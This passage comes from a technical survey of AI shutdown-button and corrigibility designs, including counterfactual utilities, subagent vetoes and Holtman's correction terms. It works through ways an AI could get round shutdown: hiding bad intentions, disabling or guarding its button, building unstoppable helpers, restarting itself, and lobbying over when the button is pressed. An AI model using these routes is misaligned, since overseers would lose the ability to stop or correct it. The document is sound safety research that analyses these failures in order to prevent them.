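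V may still give the AI reasons to deceive people. People who distrust an AI can refuse it money or materials without trying to stop it, and tailcalled accepts that, for reasons like this, V will probably reward the AI for hiding bad intentions. A footnote in *Stop button* raises the possibility of a further intervention to hold people's trust in the AI fixed as well, but notes that trust is much more abstract than trying to press a button. The design also assumes that V gives no points for what would happen in worlds where people do want to stop the AI. If it did, fixing W at 0 would no longer keep the human decision out of the task score.

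### When the wish arises

An intervention has to set W to something definite, and "a human wants to stop the AI" can describe many situations. The person might try at once or an hour from now, and the AI's score may differ between the two. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled concedes that the first version left this undefined. The repair is to choose a range of ways of wanting to stop the AI, and another range of ways of not wanting to, and to average the scores over each:

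U(π) = k·(average of E[B | do(W = s), π] over ways s of trying to stop the AI) + (average of E[V | do(W = f), π] over ways f of never trying).

Here W stands for a whole pattern of behaviour over time. In the discussion under *Stop button*, tailcalled decided that the stop branch should include any history in which someone tries to stop the AI at some point, and the continue branch only histories in which nobody ever does. The AI should therefore shut down after a single attempt, even if the person then has second thoughts.

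The range of times matters a lot. A commenter suggested that an AI would destroy its button once it was confident that people didn't want to stop it, and tailcalled agreed that it could if its policy was trained on very long simulated histories. Suppose every imagined attempt to stop the AI falls within its first year. After a year without an attempt, the AI can treat itself as being in the continue branch. Welding the button in place then has no downside for the AI and protects it from later accidents.

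Spreading the imagined attempts over the AI's working life changes the calculation. Suppose k is 1,000 and half of the accident risk, worth 5 units, comes after the first year. If a fraction x of the imagined attempts also come after that year, welding the button at the end of it loses 0.95 × 1,000 × x units. The AI leaves the button working if x is above 5/950, or about one attempt in 190. The designer must avoid any long period in which an attempt counts as practically impossible, but doesn't need to know when people will actually want to stop the AI.

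### The published version

Carey and Everitt analyse nearly the same objective under the name causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor. They intervene on the human's request for shutdown, and they subtract k when the AI fails to stop instead of adding k when it stops. The two scores always differ by k, so they rank policies in the same order. But Carey and Everitt's shutdown variable covers any shutdown, by button or otherwise, and requires the AI's helpers to stop too. In tailcalled's version, B covers only the AI itself, so helpers not connected to the button can carry on.

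Carey and Everitt prove that for some k this objective produces an AI that meets three requirements: (1) it always shuts down when asked, (2) people ask it to shut down whenever that would be better for them than letting it continue, and (3) shutting it down leaves them no worse off than a neutral level. The theorem assumes that some policy always obeys, and that for every sufficiently large k the best policies meet requirements 2 and 3.

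Their corresponding theorem for utility indifference also assumes that the AI will still be able to obey after whatever it does first in pursuit of its task, which is not true of the crane software. It further assumes that every instruction has some chance of being given. Causal indifference doesn't need this second assumption because it uses an intervention to evaluate what would follow a stop request, even if no such request would ever come.

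The theorem depends heavily on the condition that people ask at the right times. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption. They assume that an AI with no reason to influence the request will leave people well enough informed to make it. They note elsewhere that causal indifference gives an AI no incentive to inform people properly, so the assumption could easily be false.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an obedient AI does anything useful. In the worked example without the guarding option, a person's attempt fails 5% of the time, so the only listed policy that shuts the AI down with certainty after a request is the one where it always presses its own button. Any k above 19,800 produces that policy. If switching off is harmless, an AI that always switches itself off meets all three requirements. Finding a k for which the AI also does its task requires estimates, like those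 in the example, of how often accidents happen and how often people fail.

### Watching people for signs of a wish

*Stop button* lists surveillance as the first side effect. A person who wants to stop the AI might die on the way to the button, so the AI can raise its stop-branch score by watching everyone for signs of that wish and pressing the button for them as soon as it is sure. If this raised the success rate from 95% to 99%, an AI with k = 1,000 would spend up to 40 units on cameras and microphones. With k = 15,000, also in the safe range, it would spend up to 600, more than half of what the task is worth. The problem arises because a maximiser never treats a 95% success rate as good enough. tailcalled doesn't consider it a terrible problem but would prefer an AI that was less obsessed with the button.

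People's privacy is not part of the score unless V includes it. An AI could learn who wants to stop it by putting a button in every room or by reading everybody's messages, and it would choose between them on cost and reliability alone.

The weight k also determines how much evidence the AI needs before it stops. One commenter worried that if V is large compared with B, the AI will fear being shut down by a faked camera image and will disable anything that could stop it before it is certain. tailcalled replied that the sizes of the utilities have to be balanced against the costs of the two kinds of error. For an AI that must decide on a single signal, such as a man walking quickly towards the button, stopping pays if

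k × Pr(signal | W = 1) > 1,000 × Pr(signal | W = 0).

At k = 1,000, the AI stops if the signal is more likely when someone wants to stop it than when nobody does. At k = 15, the signal has to be about 67 times more likely. Both weights fall in the range where the AI leaves its button alone, but at k = 15 it would discount much of what people did short of pressing the button.

### Keeping people alive

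If everyone who could press the button is dead, nobody can show a wish to stop the AI, so B is 0 in the stop branch. Killing them all therefore has the same effect on B as disabling the button. In the example, the AI loses 0.95k by doing this and gains at most 10 units. This gives the AI a reason not to kill people and a reason to protect them from others, even if V assigns no value to human life.

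*Stop button* describes a case in which an AI starts turning the world into paperclips because V rewards this. People notice and press the button, and the AI stops after converting a large part of the world. If nobody has died, B and V are both high. If some people have died, B drops to a middling value and V stays high. The conversion itself doesn't lower either score, so the AI has no reason to avoid starting a bad project, even though the design lets people end one.

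An AI can also protect people's lives without protecting their welfare. The worst case that tailcalled considers is an AI that keeps people alive in conditions worse than death. Someone confined to a small room with a button on the wall can reveal a wish to stop the AI as well as anyone else, and perhaps more reliably than someone far from a button. The prisoner would presumably press the button straight away, but that prospect doesn't deter the AI from building the room, because it evaluates its policy in a continue branch where nobody tries to stop it, however badly they are treated.

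### No reason to please anyone

An AI with the two-branch utility treats its own conduct as having no effect on whether people want to stop it, so it doesn't try to avoid giving them a reason to. Suppose a noisier way of doing the task raises its continue-branch score from 990 to 991 but angers everyone who can hear it. The AI adopts the noisier method, people switch it off, and the task goes unfinished. As tailcalled acknowledges, any concern for what people like has to be written into V.

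The missing motive is the same one that would have made the AI manipulate people. If the threat of the button could make the AI behave well, it could also make it hide its bad behaviour, and hiding may be easier. The design removes both incentives, so the AI may need to be stopped often, and the developer has to revise V each time.

The AI still has a reason to influence decisions that affect the button, other than the decision to press it. In another case from *Stop button*, a friendly AI does so well that people decide nobody should ever stop it, and they destroy the button. V is high, but B is low, because anyone who later wanted to stop the AI couldn't. If the AI instead persuades them to keep the button, both scores are high. That persuasion is benign, but the protection against manipulation is narrow, because the intervention fixes only whether people want to stop the AI. The AI can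 still influence all their other opinions, including how accessible they think the button should be.

### When outsiders change the wish

The hardest cases for the design involve aliens who want to turn people into creatures like themselves, contrary to V. If the aliens reach the button and press it, the AI stops and they win, so B is high and V is low. If the AI destroys the button to prevent this and then fights them off, V is high and B is low. The best response, as in the worked example, is to guard the button against everyone but humans while watching for any human who wants it pressed, which makes both scores high.

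So the aliens instead alter people's brains to make them want to stop the AI, and the AI presses the button for them. In *Stop button* this outcome again gets a high B and a high V, although the AI is now off and nothing is left to oppose the aliens. B is high because people wanted the AI to stop and it did. V is high because it is scored in the continue branch, where an intervention holds everyone's wish at "carry on", so the aliens' tampering has no effect.

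The AI therefore has no reason to defend the human decision against third parties. If protecting people's minds from the aliens would lower V by 5 units and otherwise affect only whether people want to stop the AI, the AI scores 5 units higher without the protection. Similarly, if a rival company tricked the operators with forged reports of a malfunction, the AI would have no incentive to expose the forgery in order to stay on. An AI that did correct people's reasons for stopping it would have a motive to influence W, and the design is meant to remove that motive. The AI might still resist the aliens for other reasons, for example if V gives weight to people's minds being left intact.

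### Whose wish counts

The discussion so far has relied on the phrase "a human". Taken literally, it means that the AI may carry on only if nobody in the world wants to stop it. tailcalled calls such a consensus obviously unrealistic. Somebody among billions of people would object on the first day, and an AI built to find and assist anyone who wants to stop it would shut down at once. The literal reading also gives the AI a reason to monitor everyone.

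The wish could instead belong to one named person, the AI's operator. This would make W far easier to define and limit the surveillance to a single household, but the AI would have no reason to keep anyone except the operator alive and able to reach the button. Other people's objections would count only if they persuaded the operator, and anyone who gained control of the operator could decide whether the AI shuts down.

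*Stop button* also considers counting whoever is nearby, but raises the question of what happens if nobody is. An AI that can move, or can close its doors to visitors, could partly control who counts as nearby. Unless the definition fixed the group in advance, the AI could influence the human decision by choosing the humans, and the intervention on W wouldn't prevent this. tailcalled leaves the choice open, saying the best solution is unknown.

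## How much weight each decision gets

The two-branch utility gives the stop branch a constant weight, k, and Olah and Taylor's score, which intervenes on the button, uses a constant weight, a. Constant weights keep the AI from gaining by making a press more or less likely, but they also stay the same when the AI gets evidence about a press that it did nothing to produce. If a is one half, an AI can see someone pressing its button and still plan as though a press were only as likely as no press.

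### Bad bets

Suppose someone has a finger on the button and a press is 99% likely. A trader offers the AI a coupon that pays $1 if the button stays unpressed, so the fair price is 1 cent. In Olah and Taylor's score, the coupon pays out only in the case do(P = 0), which has a weight of 1 − a. If the AI values a dollar equally in both cases, it will pay up to 1 − a dollars, which is 50 cents when a = 0.5. The finger doesn't affect this price because an intervention on the button cuts the button off from its causes, including the finger.

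*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* mentions that a nearby agent with more conventional beliefs could offer such bets. A trader who sells the coupon at 49 cents makes 48 cents on average. When the chance of a press is only 1%, the trader can sell the AI the opposite coupon, which pays $1 if someone does press, and make the same average profit. The AI's price is always 50 cents, so anyone who can tell whether people are about to press the button can make money from the AI. A trader who has sold the AI many no-press coupons also has a reason to provoke a press.

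Constant weights can also make the AI worse at ordinary work. Suppose the AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards the button goes down if the coin landed heads and stays up if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if it stays up, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But the AI's score gives each button outcome a weight of 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. Following the coin therefore scores 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25, while always making a paperclip scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So the AI always makes a paperclip and earns an average of 1.5 instead of 2.5.

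Setting a to the overall chance of a press doesn't help. If people press the button on 2% of days, a is 0.02, and an AI will pay up to 98 cents for the no-press coupon even when someone has a finger on its button.

Taylor's earlier write-up, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, ties the weight to the actual chance of a press in this way, and its ten-step game shows a further problem. At each step the AI can make a paperclip or shut down, among other options, and a human presses the button once there are eight paperclips. If nobody presses the button, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, it is the number of steps the AI spends switched off. One of the optimal policies is to make seven paperclips in half the games and ten in the other half, which means carrying on after the press in half the games. The chance of a press is then exactly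 one half, which makes a paperclip and a step switched off equally valuable, so the AI can get the best score without stopping in the games where the press occurs. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent the extra paperclips but couldn't find a stable one.

### Defending against a backstop

A backstop is a second way to stop the AI, such as dismantling it, if the button fails. The bombs in the previous section were an example, and Taylor credits Yudkowsky with noticing that the AI has a reason to prevent their use. With constant weights, this reason doesn't weaken as a button press approaches.

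Suppose someone's finger is already on the button. In the case do(P = 0), the button jams, and suppose people then dismantle the AI 80% of the time, which reduces V from 1,000 to 0. Preventing this adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 to the AI's score. That case gets half the weight in the score, even though the actual chance that the button stays up may be only one in a hundred. The AI would therefore still devote substantial resources to surviving an attempt to dismantle it, even moments before an almost certain shutdown. Taylor considers telling people not to use other means if the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic.

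### Weights that follow the evidence

One remedy is to let the AI learn from what people do without letting it gain by changing what they do. Let h stand for people's visible behaviour before the button moves, such as a finger resting on it or nobody in the room. Before the AI chooses a policy, its model supplies the frequency of each h and the chance q(h) that a press follows. The learned score is then the average, over all h, of

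q(h)·E[S | do(h, P = 1), π] + (1 − q(h))·E[V | do(h, P = 0), π].

The interventions now fix people's behaviour as well as the button. The AI gains nothing by luring someone into putting a finger on the button, because the weights don't depend on its policy. But once it sees a finger there, only the terms with a finger on the button matter to what it does next. In those terms, a press has 99 times the weight of no press, so the AI will pay only 1 cent for the coupon. Preventing its dismantling adds 0.01 × 800 = 8 to its score instead of 400. If h also includes the coin, the AI makes staples after tails.

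This rule also makes the AI prepare more for shutdown as shutdown becomes more likely. If people start walking towards the button after the AI makes far too many paperclips, it can begin shutting down safely before they arrive, which reduces the damage.

The AI still has some incentive to resist. A gain of 8 is enough to make a very capable maximiser defend itself if doing so takes little effort, though a system that doesn't pursue every small gain probably wouldn't. The rule also fails if people distrust the button and arrive with tools instead. A press really is unlikely then, so nearly all the weight is on V and the AI has almost the full incentive to keep them out.

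Moving the intervention from the button to the human wish W, as the two-branch utility does, achieves part of the same thing with a constant weight. A finger on the button is an effect of the wish, so it still counts as evidence. Suppose the two branches start with equal weight and a finger appears 99 times as often when someone wants to stop the AI as when nobody does. Once the AI sees the finger, the stop branch has 99% of the weight, and the AI will pay only 1 cent for the coupon. (It starts from even odds, however, even if people hardly ever want to stop it.)

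The same problem arises with evidence about the causes of the wish. Suppose the AI has just dropped a crane load on a parked lorry, and its operators try to stop it after 99 out of 100 accidents of this kind. The intervention on W cuts the link from the accident to their wish, so the AI will still pay up to 50 cents for a coupon that pays $1 if nobody tries to stop it.

### When the AI's model is wrong

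The learned rule depends on the AI's own estimate of q, which is a serious weakness in a shutdown button. People need the button mainly when the AI has got something wrong, and an AI that misjudges its own conduct will probably also misjudge how likely people are to stop it.

Suppose that, because of a faulty model, the AI puts the chance of a button press at one in a million, and its sensor falsely reports a press once in a thousand cases. If somebody then presses the button, the AI considers a false report about a thousand times more likely than a real press, so the stop case gets only about 0.1% of the weight even after the report. If a proper shutdown and a finished task are each worth 1,000, the AI carries on. If q is exactly 0, no report can change its decision.

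Systems that learn what people value have a similar weakness. They have an incentive to obey a shutdown instruction if they can learn something from it about which actions lead to valuable outcomes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which errors a programmer might make in the system's model of the reward remove this incentive. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to help a human whose values it has to infer.) Carey and Everitt add that a CIRL system may also ignore instructions if the human giving them is not fully rational. In both designs, whether the AI obeys depends on a model that may itself have failed.

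The remedy is to let the AI become certain that a press is coming but never certain that it isn't. The rule, called lower-bounded counterfactual corrigibility, keeps the learned score but replaces the stop weight q(h) with

ℓ + (1 − ℓ)·q(h),

where ℓ is the smallest weight that the stop case can have. The continue case gets the rest, (1 − ℓ)·(1 − q(h)).

If ℓ = 0.1 and someone has a finger on the button, the stop weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.991, leaving 0.009 for the continue case. With the same ℓ, if the AI is wrongly certain that nobody will press, the stop weight is 0.1 instead of 0. The table compares this rule with a constant weight of one half and with the purely learned rule.

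| Rule | Stop weight, finger on button | Highest price for the coupon | Gain from preventing dismantling | Stop weight if wrongly certain of no press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one half | 0.5 | 50 cents | 400 | 0.5 |
| Learned | 0.99 | 1 cent | 8 | 0 |
| Learned, with ℓ = 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.9 cents | 7.2 | 0.1 |

The lower bound also solves the problem of the faulty sensor. Before the report, the AI gives the stop case a weight of about 0.1. A real press always produces a report, and the sensor gives a false report in a thousandth of the remaining cases, which have a weight of about 0.9. After the report, the stop case has a weight of about 0.1 against 0.0009 for a false report, or about 99% of the total, so the AI shuts down.

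This protects against only one kind of error. The AI still relies on its model to predict what would happen after a press. If it wrongly believes a wire has nothing to do with shutdown, no amount of weight on the stop case will make it look after the wire.

### What a guaranteed weight costs

The lower bound makes bad bets smaller but doesn't eliminate them. If the AI is certain, correctly, that nobody will press the button, a coupon that pays $1 on a press is worthless, but with ℓ = 0.1 the AI will pay up to 10 cents for it. A designer could instead raise q to ℓ when it is below ℓ and otherwise leave it unchanged. The AI would then value the no-press coupon at exactly 1 cent again when the finger is on the button, but it would still pay up to 10 cents for the press coupon when nobody will press.

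This looks unavoidable, because if the stop weight never falls below ℓ but the true chance of a press does, the AI's weights differ from the true odds and a better-informed trader can take advantage of the difference. The argument covers any score that is a weighted sum of the two cases, as long as the AI values money in both. That it extends to every possible design is a conjecture, though the impossibility proof mentioned earlier lends it some support.

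Judging each plan by its worst score under several estimates doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose the AI is rightly certain that the shutdown button won't be pressed, but also scores each plan at even odds of a press and goes by the lower score. One plan is worth 100 for the task and 60 for shutdown, and another is worth 90 and 80. Their lower scores are 80 and 85, so the AI chooses the second plan and gives up 10 units of the task to prepare for a shutdown that won't happen.

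*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth's design that came up in the 2025 thread, replaces the weights with bargaining between two subagents, each with a veto over what the AI does. One pursues V as though the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the other pursues S as though someone will certainly press it. According to a reply in the discussion, the combined agent would act on a probability of a press that mostly reflects the subagents' relative bargaining power, not the evidence.

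Taylor commented there that such an agent could lose money to one that recognises the link between people pressing the button and the button going down. Someone replied that this might be acceptable, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways, but that it would be better to avoid it. Another commenter objected more strongly that acting on false beliefs makes an agent less capable, and that a solution to the shutdown problem isn't supposed to reduce capability. One suggested fix is to add a subagent that uses the unaltered model of the world and whose only goal is to make money from the AI's internal bets, which should move the AI's odds back towards the real ones. It is an open question whether this would also give the AI a reason to influence the button.

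Bad bets matter little if shutting down properly takes few resources. If the AI can reliably get the full stop score with what it already has, extra weight on the stop case gives it no reason to take anything away from the task. An example from the same discussion is an investment that loses 1 unit of V now and returns 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain of shutdown at the next step would veto the investment if it counted the loss and ignored the returns. But if the investment doesn't affect how well the AI shuts down, that subagent has no reason to veto it.

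If money is useless to the AI after a press, the weights no longer affect its bets for money, as long as the continue case gets some weight. The AI will pay almost a dollar for the no-press coupon, because it loses its stake only after a press, when it has no use for the money. This isn't a mistake by the AI's own score, but the owners of the money may consider it one.

A maximiser may never reach the point where the stop score can't be improved, since it can always put a little more effort into making shutdown slightly more reliable. A system that optimises less hard is more likely to reach that point. The surroundings also matter. In a volatile world with many other threats to the button, keeping it working could take a lot of resources, and even a small guaranteed weight could divert a lot of effort from the task.

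The choice of rule also depends on what the button does. If it switches a factory AI to a different product, such as tables, preparing for the switch may take a lot of material and an occasional failure to switch is tolerable, so the purely learned rule is better. If the button shuts the AI down, a failure could be disastrous, so the lower bound is worth using even though it leads to some bad bets.

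How many bad bets depends on what the AI could gain by disabling its button. Suppose a proper shutdown is worth 1,000, and letting the wire from the button corrode saves 10 units of V. An AI that is certain nobody will press the button maintains the wire only if

ℓ × 1,000 > (1 − ℓ) × 10,

which means that ℓ must be above about 0.0099. This is the lower end of the range for k in another form. With ℓ at 1%, the AI overpays for a $1 coupon by at most a cent. But if neglecting the wire saves 500 units, ℓ has to be above one third, and the AI may overpay by more than 33 cents.

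## Extending shutdown to copies, helpers and successors

An AI with the two-branch utility can obey every request to stop and still leave its work running on another machine. The stop score B covers only the AI itself, so it doesn't fall if a second machine with no connection to the button carries on the same task. *Stop button* acknowledges this problem, and in the comments tailcalled calls it the proposal's main flaw.

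### The delegation gap

Suppose the AI in the earlier example, where the finished task is worth 1,000, can also build a helper that does the task equally well but doesn't respond to the button. Building the helper lowers the AI's payoff by c units.

| Policy | B in the stop branch | V in the continue branch | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.95 | 990 | 0.95k + 990 |
| Guard it and help people reach it | 0.99 | 999 | 0.99k + 999 |
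| Leave it alone and build the helper | 0.95 | 1,000 − c | 0.95k + 1,000 − c |
| Build the helper, then press the button | 1 | 1,000 − c | k + 1,000 − c |

The helper protects the task from accidents, because someone who trips and falls on the button stops only the original AI. tailcalled recognized this reason to delegate but thought it was weak because accidents are rare. Nate Soares pointed out that an AI with an unconnected copy of itself can also press its own button. It then gets a perfect stop score in one branch and a finished task in the other.

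In the example, this beats guarding the button whenever c is below 0.01k + 1, which is 11 units at k = 1,000 and 501 at k = 50,000. Raising k fixed the problem of an AI disabling its button, but it makes this problem worse.

Even without a second machine, the AI could arrange to be switched on again after shutting down, as tailcalled noticed while answering Soares. B doesn't depend on what happens after the AI has stopped, so once restarted, the AI still has its stop score and can pursue V without keeping the button usable. It loses only the time it spends switched off.

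Rewarding the AI for more shutdowns would not help. One commenter imagined copies of an AI working in pairs, each with a robot hand over the other's button, shutting down and restoring each other as fast as the hands could move. tailcalled replied that the copies would gain nothing from this, because B refers to one AI and its own button. But a score that added up the shutdowns of all the copies would reward this behaviour. Carey and Everitt avoid both problems by requiring the AI and all its helpers to stop, but someone then has to define what counts as a helper.

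### A penalty on impact

The repair that tailcalled suggests is to replace the stop score with a penalty on impact, I, a measure of how much the AI changes the world. With a weight, the utility becomes

U(π) = −k·E[I | do(W = 1), π] + E[V | do(W = 0), π].

The button no longer appears in the formula, although tailcalled would still install one, as on any dangerous machine. The stop branch penalizes changes to the world, whichever machine makes them. A helper or restarted AI that finishes the task after people have asked the AI to stop changes the world about as much as the AI would have. If that is an impact of 1,000, even a k of 0.02 gives a penalty of 20, which outweighs the 10 units that the helper saves.

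The hard part is deciding what to compare the world with. If the comparison is with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, a building that the AI finished before anyone objected counts as impact. The AI doesn't know at the start whether it will be asked to stop, so it has a reason to build less. It might also respond to a stop request by pulling the building down.

Another candidate for the comparison is a world in which the AI and everything it controls stop at the moment of the request. Work done before the request then adds nothing to the measured impact, but the measure requires a definition of what the AI controls, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also count lowering a crane safely as impact. Whatever the comparison, the measure has to cover effects far into the future, or the AI could build a helper that waits until the measuring is over.

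tailcalled says the idea isn't thought through. A related idea in the same discussion is to confine a paperclip-making AI to one factory by requiring the outside world to turn out as if the factory's raw materials had simply vanished and paperclips had appeared at its door. That would allow the intended product and rule out other effects, but tailcalled notes that it conflicts with the conservation laws of physics. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of five separate scores, using a measure called Attainable Utility Preservation, which penalises changes in what the AI could achieve if it had other goals.

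### Two subagents, each with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) includes successors in the problem from the start. The AI's "children" must respond to the button without manipulating it, and so must their children.

Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* why an AI that maximises a single expected score is unlikely to work. The AI should prefer good outcomes to poor ones when nobody presses the button, but it should not give anything up to cause or prevent a press. If it were indifferent between a pressed outcome and every unpressed one, it would also have to be indifferent between good and poor unpressed outcomes. So it must leave pressed and unpressed outcomes unranked, but a single expected score always ranks one above the other or ties them. A committee can leave them unranked if each member can block a decision.

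The model has two steps: the AI acts, the button then goes down or stays up, and the AI sees the result and acts again. The two subagents from the previous section, each certain of a different button state, have these aims:

- The task subagent maximises E[V | do(P = 0), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[S | do(P = 1), observations].

At each step, the two subagents must agree on an action. If either refuses, the AI takes a default action fixed in advance. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents reason extremely well, that they can make binding contracts with each other, and that the default is not the best outcome for either of them.

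The subagents first bet on whether the button will be pressed. The task subagent offers to give up all control if it is. Because the task subagent acts as though a press can't happen, it expects to lose nothing by this offer. The shutdown subagent makes the opposite offer for the same reason, and each expects to gain a great deal from the exchange. Once the button's state is known, one of them has complete control of the second step, so the AI pursues S after a press and V otherwise.

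The veto protects the first step. Suppose the AI is partway through a building and is choosing what to leave in charge of the site. (The figures are for illustration.)

| First action | V if the button stays up | S if the button goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Default: do nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Build a successor that obeys the button | 990 | 50 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 1,000 | −500 |

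The task subagent prefers the successor that ignores the button, because it saves 10 units. The shutdown subagent vetoes that successor because it would keep working after the button was pressed, which is far worse than the default. Both subagents do better with the obedient successor than with the default, so they can agree on it. A weighted sum of their scores would give the same answer here for any reasonable weight. But if ignoring the button saved ten million units, the sum would need a much larger weight on the shutdown score, while the veto would still work.

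The veto guarantees only that the first action is no worse than the default on either score, not that every successor obeys. Wentworth and Lorell say that the AI could build a successor that maximises only V, if this somehow did no harm by the standard of S. If S were the stop score B, the delegation gap would reopen, because an unconnected helper doesn't lower B and the shutdown subagent would have no reason to object. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* assumes that the goal after a press includes shutting down the AI's tools and children, so the veto design relies on someone being able to write that goal down.

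### Can the subagents rig the button together?

A committee could still manipulate the button if its members both gained by it. One commenter imagined a paperclip lottery, with these three equally likely cases:

- the button is pressed, and both scores are 0;
- the button is not pressed, and both scores are 0;
- the AI gets control of the button, with V worth 6 and S worth −6.

Suppose the subagents used ordinary conditional averages. If they plan to press the button in the third case, the task subagent averages only over the second case and gets 0. The shutdown subagent averages over the first and third and gets −3. If they plan to leave the button up, the task subagent gets 3 and the shutdown subagent gets 0. Both are better off, so they would agree to leave the button up whenever the AI wins the lottery.

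Wentworth replied that the subagents use interventions. Whatever they plan to do in the third case, the task subagent's average over all three cases is 2 with the button forced up, and the shutdown subagent's is −2 with it forced down, so neither gains from the scheme. The commenter accepted the correction. Wentworth and Lorell are less sure of this claim than of their others, because a bet with an outside agent might still give the AI a reason to influence the button.

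The bets between the subagents raise another difficulty if the AI runs for longer than two steps. A commenter suggested that the subagents would agree to build a successor that checks the button once and then pursues the winner's goal forever. If nobody pressed the button in the first round, later presses would do nothing.

Wentworth and Lorell's extension deals with this by using one subagent for each time someone might first press the button, plus one for the case where nobody ever does. The subagent for day 200 acts as though the button will stay up through day 199 and go down on day 200, so it would veto a successor that checks the button only on day 1. With one possible press time per day for a year, the AI has 366 subagents.

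However, adding subagents makes it more likely that at least one will veto a plan. If each of the 366 subagents independently blocked a plan 1% of the time, about 97% of plans would fail. One commenter replied that subagents for neighbouring times want nearly the same thing, so their vetoes wouldn't be independent. Wentworth and Lorell also hope to use the method for richer instructions than a single button, with a subagent for every possible sequence of instructions. Thirty yes-or-no instructions would need more than a billion subagents, and there is less reason to expect these subagents to agree.

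### Investments, defaults and bargaining

Thornley gave the example of an investment that loses 1 unit now and returns 10 at each later step. He worried that the shutdown subagent would block every plan of this kind. Wentworth answered that the subagent maximises S, which the investment may not affect.

That works only if S ignores how well the task went before the press. In the version with many press times, a designer might want the subagent for day 200 to care about good work on the first 199 days. But if the subagents for early presses cared about the task too, Thornley's objection would apply to them. An investment that does make shutdown harder, such as a contract the AI can't leave, would also be vetoed. The task subagent could then try to win agreement by setting aside resources for shutting down.

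The default action is harder to settle. Doing nothing is the obvious choice because it is fairly safe, but if no action is better by the standard of S, the shutdown subagent can veto everything else and still do as well as possible by that standard. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need an S by which some action is better than doing nothing, and they call finding one the most important new problem their design creates.

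One commenter proposed adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent one point. The task subagent could promise to take this action after a button press in exchange for freedom to act before it. This would let the AI start acting, but a plan could make shutdown almost one point worse and still leave the shutdown subagent better off than the default. Another commenter thought that choosing a default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

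Even with a good default, the subagents still have to divide the gains from agreeing. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the task subagent, so that people can see what the AI does when it is mainly pursuing V. A commenter objected that a subagent with a real veto can demand an equal share and block everything until it gets one. Making some vetoes fail at random would weaken that threat, but if the shutdown subagent's veto failed one time in ten, its protection against unstoppable successors would fail just as often.

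The subagents might not stay within the rules, either. Each would be better off without the other's veto, and one commenter expected them to try to murder each other before anyone pressed the button. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly set aside the question of how to prevent a subagent from breaking out and acting alone. (They also leave open the bad bets with outsiders that the previous section described.)

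### A button in a vault

Neither subagent believes that people affect the button, so neither has a motive to keep people near it. Nothing in the design gives the AI a reason to avoid a plan that would kill the operators as a side effect. A commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would allow the button to be removed, since it acts as though the button will be pressed anyway, and Wentworth confirmed that it would. The hope is that the task subagent won't bother to remove a button that it treats as certain to stay unpressed.

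Another commenter argued that the AI would keep people away from the button, which is worse than neglecting it. Both subagents have bet everything on the button's state, so both want an accurate reading, and people might cut the wires or stand between the button and the camera. The AI would therefore want the button in a high-security vault full of sensors, with no humans inside. It also has a reason to install the locked cover that Olah and Taylor's AI was indifferent to.

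The subagents' interest in accurate readings also helps with copies. A commenter predicted that the subagents would copy themselves without the part that relays the button's signal, because they would expect the right signal to arrive anyway. Wentworth replied that the subagents are certain only of the button's state. A broken wire can still mislead a copy, which is bad for both subagents, so they have a reason to copy the wire too. Copying is then harmless in the sense that each copy responds to the button, even if the button is in a vault.

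Moving the interventions from the button P to the human wish W should solve the vault problem for the same reason it solved the locked cover problem. In the comments on *Stop button*, tailcalled suggested combining the human-centred design with an earlier subagent argument by Wentworth, but had not worked out how and didn't know how to train such a system.

### Holtman's correction terms

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) returns to the older approach of compensation and claims to meet all the requirements that Soares and colleagues set, including the one about successors. In Holtman's model, the agent's reward function is part of the physical world, so the agent can lose or rewrite it. Soares and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman argues that they got this result partly because nothing in their model could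 damage the utility function.

The running example is a car factory with a button that people press to mean "stop making petrol cars". Each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can bring the press forward or delay it by building nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and spending the rest of its effort on lobbying.

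Holtman simulated an agent with perfect knowledge of this small world. Without correction, it lobbied for a later press, and with enough influence it delayed the press for all 25 steps of the factory's life. Adjusting the rewards by hand stopped the lobbying only when an electric car was worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

The first correction is a payment at the moment of the press, in the same form as the correction term of 2015:

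payment = (what a task agent could earn from here) − (what a stop agent could earn from here).

Here a task agent keeps pursuing the original goal, and a stop agent pursues the goal meant for after the button is pressed. Both calculations start from the actual state of the world, so the agent gains nothing by choosing actions for what they indicate rather than what they cause. With this reward adjustment, the simulated agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, however much lobbying power it had.

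Like the 2015 design, the agent didn't prepare for a button press. When Holtman let it double its petrol production by giving up one step's output, it did so even in step 6, just before the press, and never used the improvement. In another run, it let the electric line fail in step 10 rather than give up one petrol car in step 3 to save it.

A second correction therefore fines the agent 10,000 at any step from which a stop agent could not earn at least 5. The fine applies both before the press and in the imagined future used to calculate the payment. The agent with both corrections saved the electric line.

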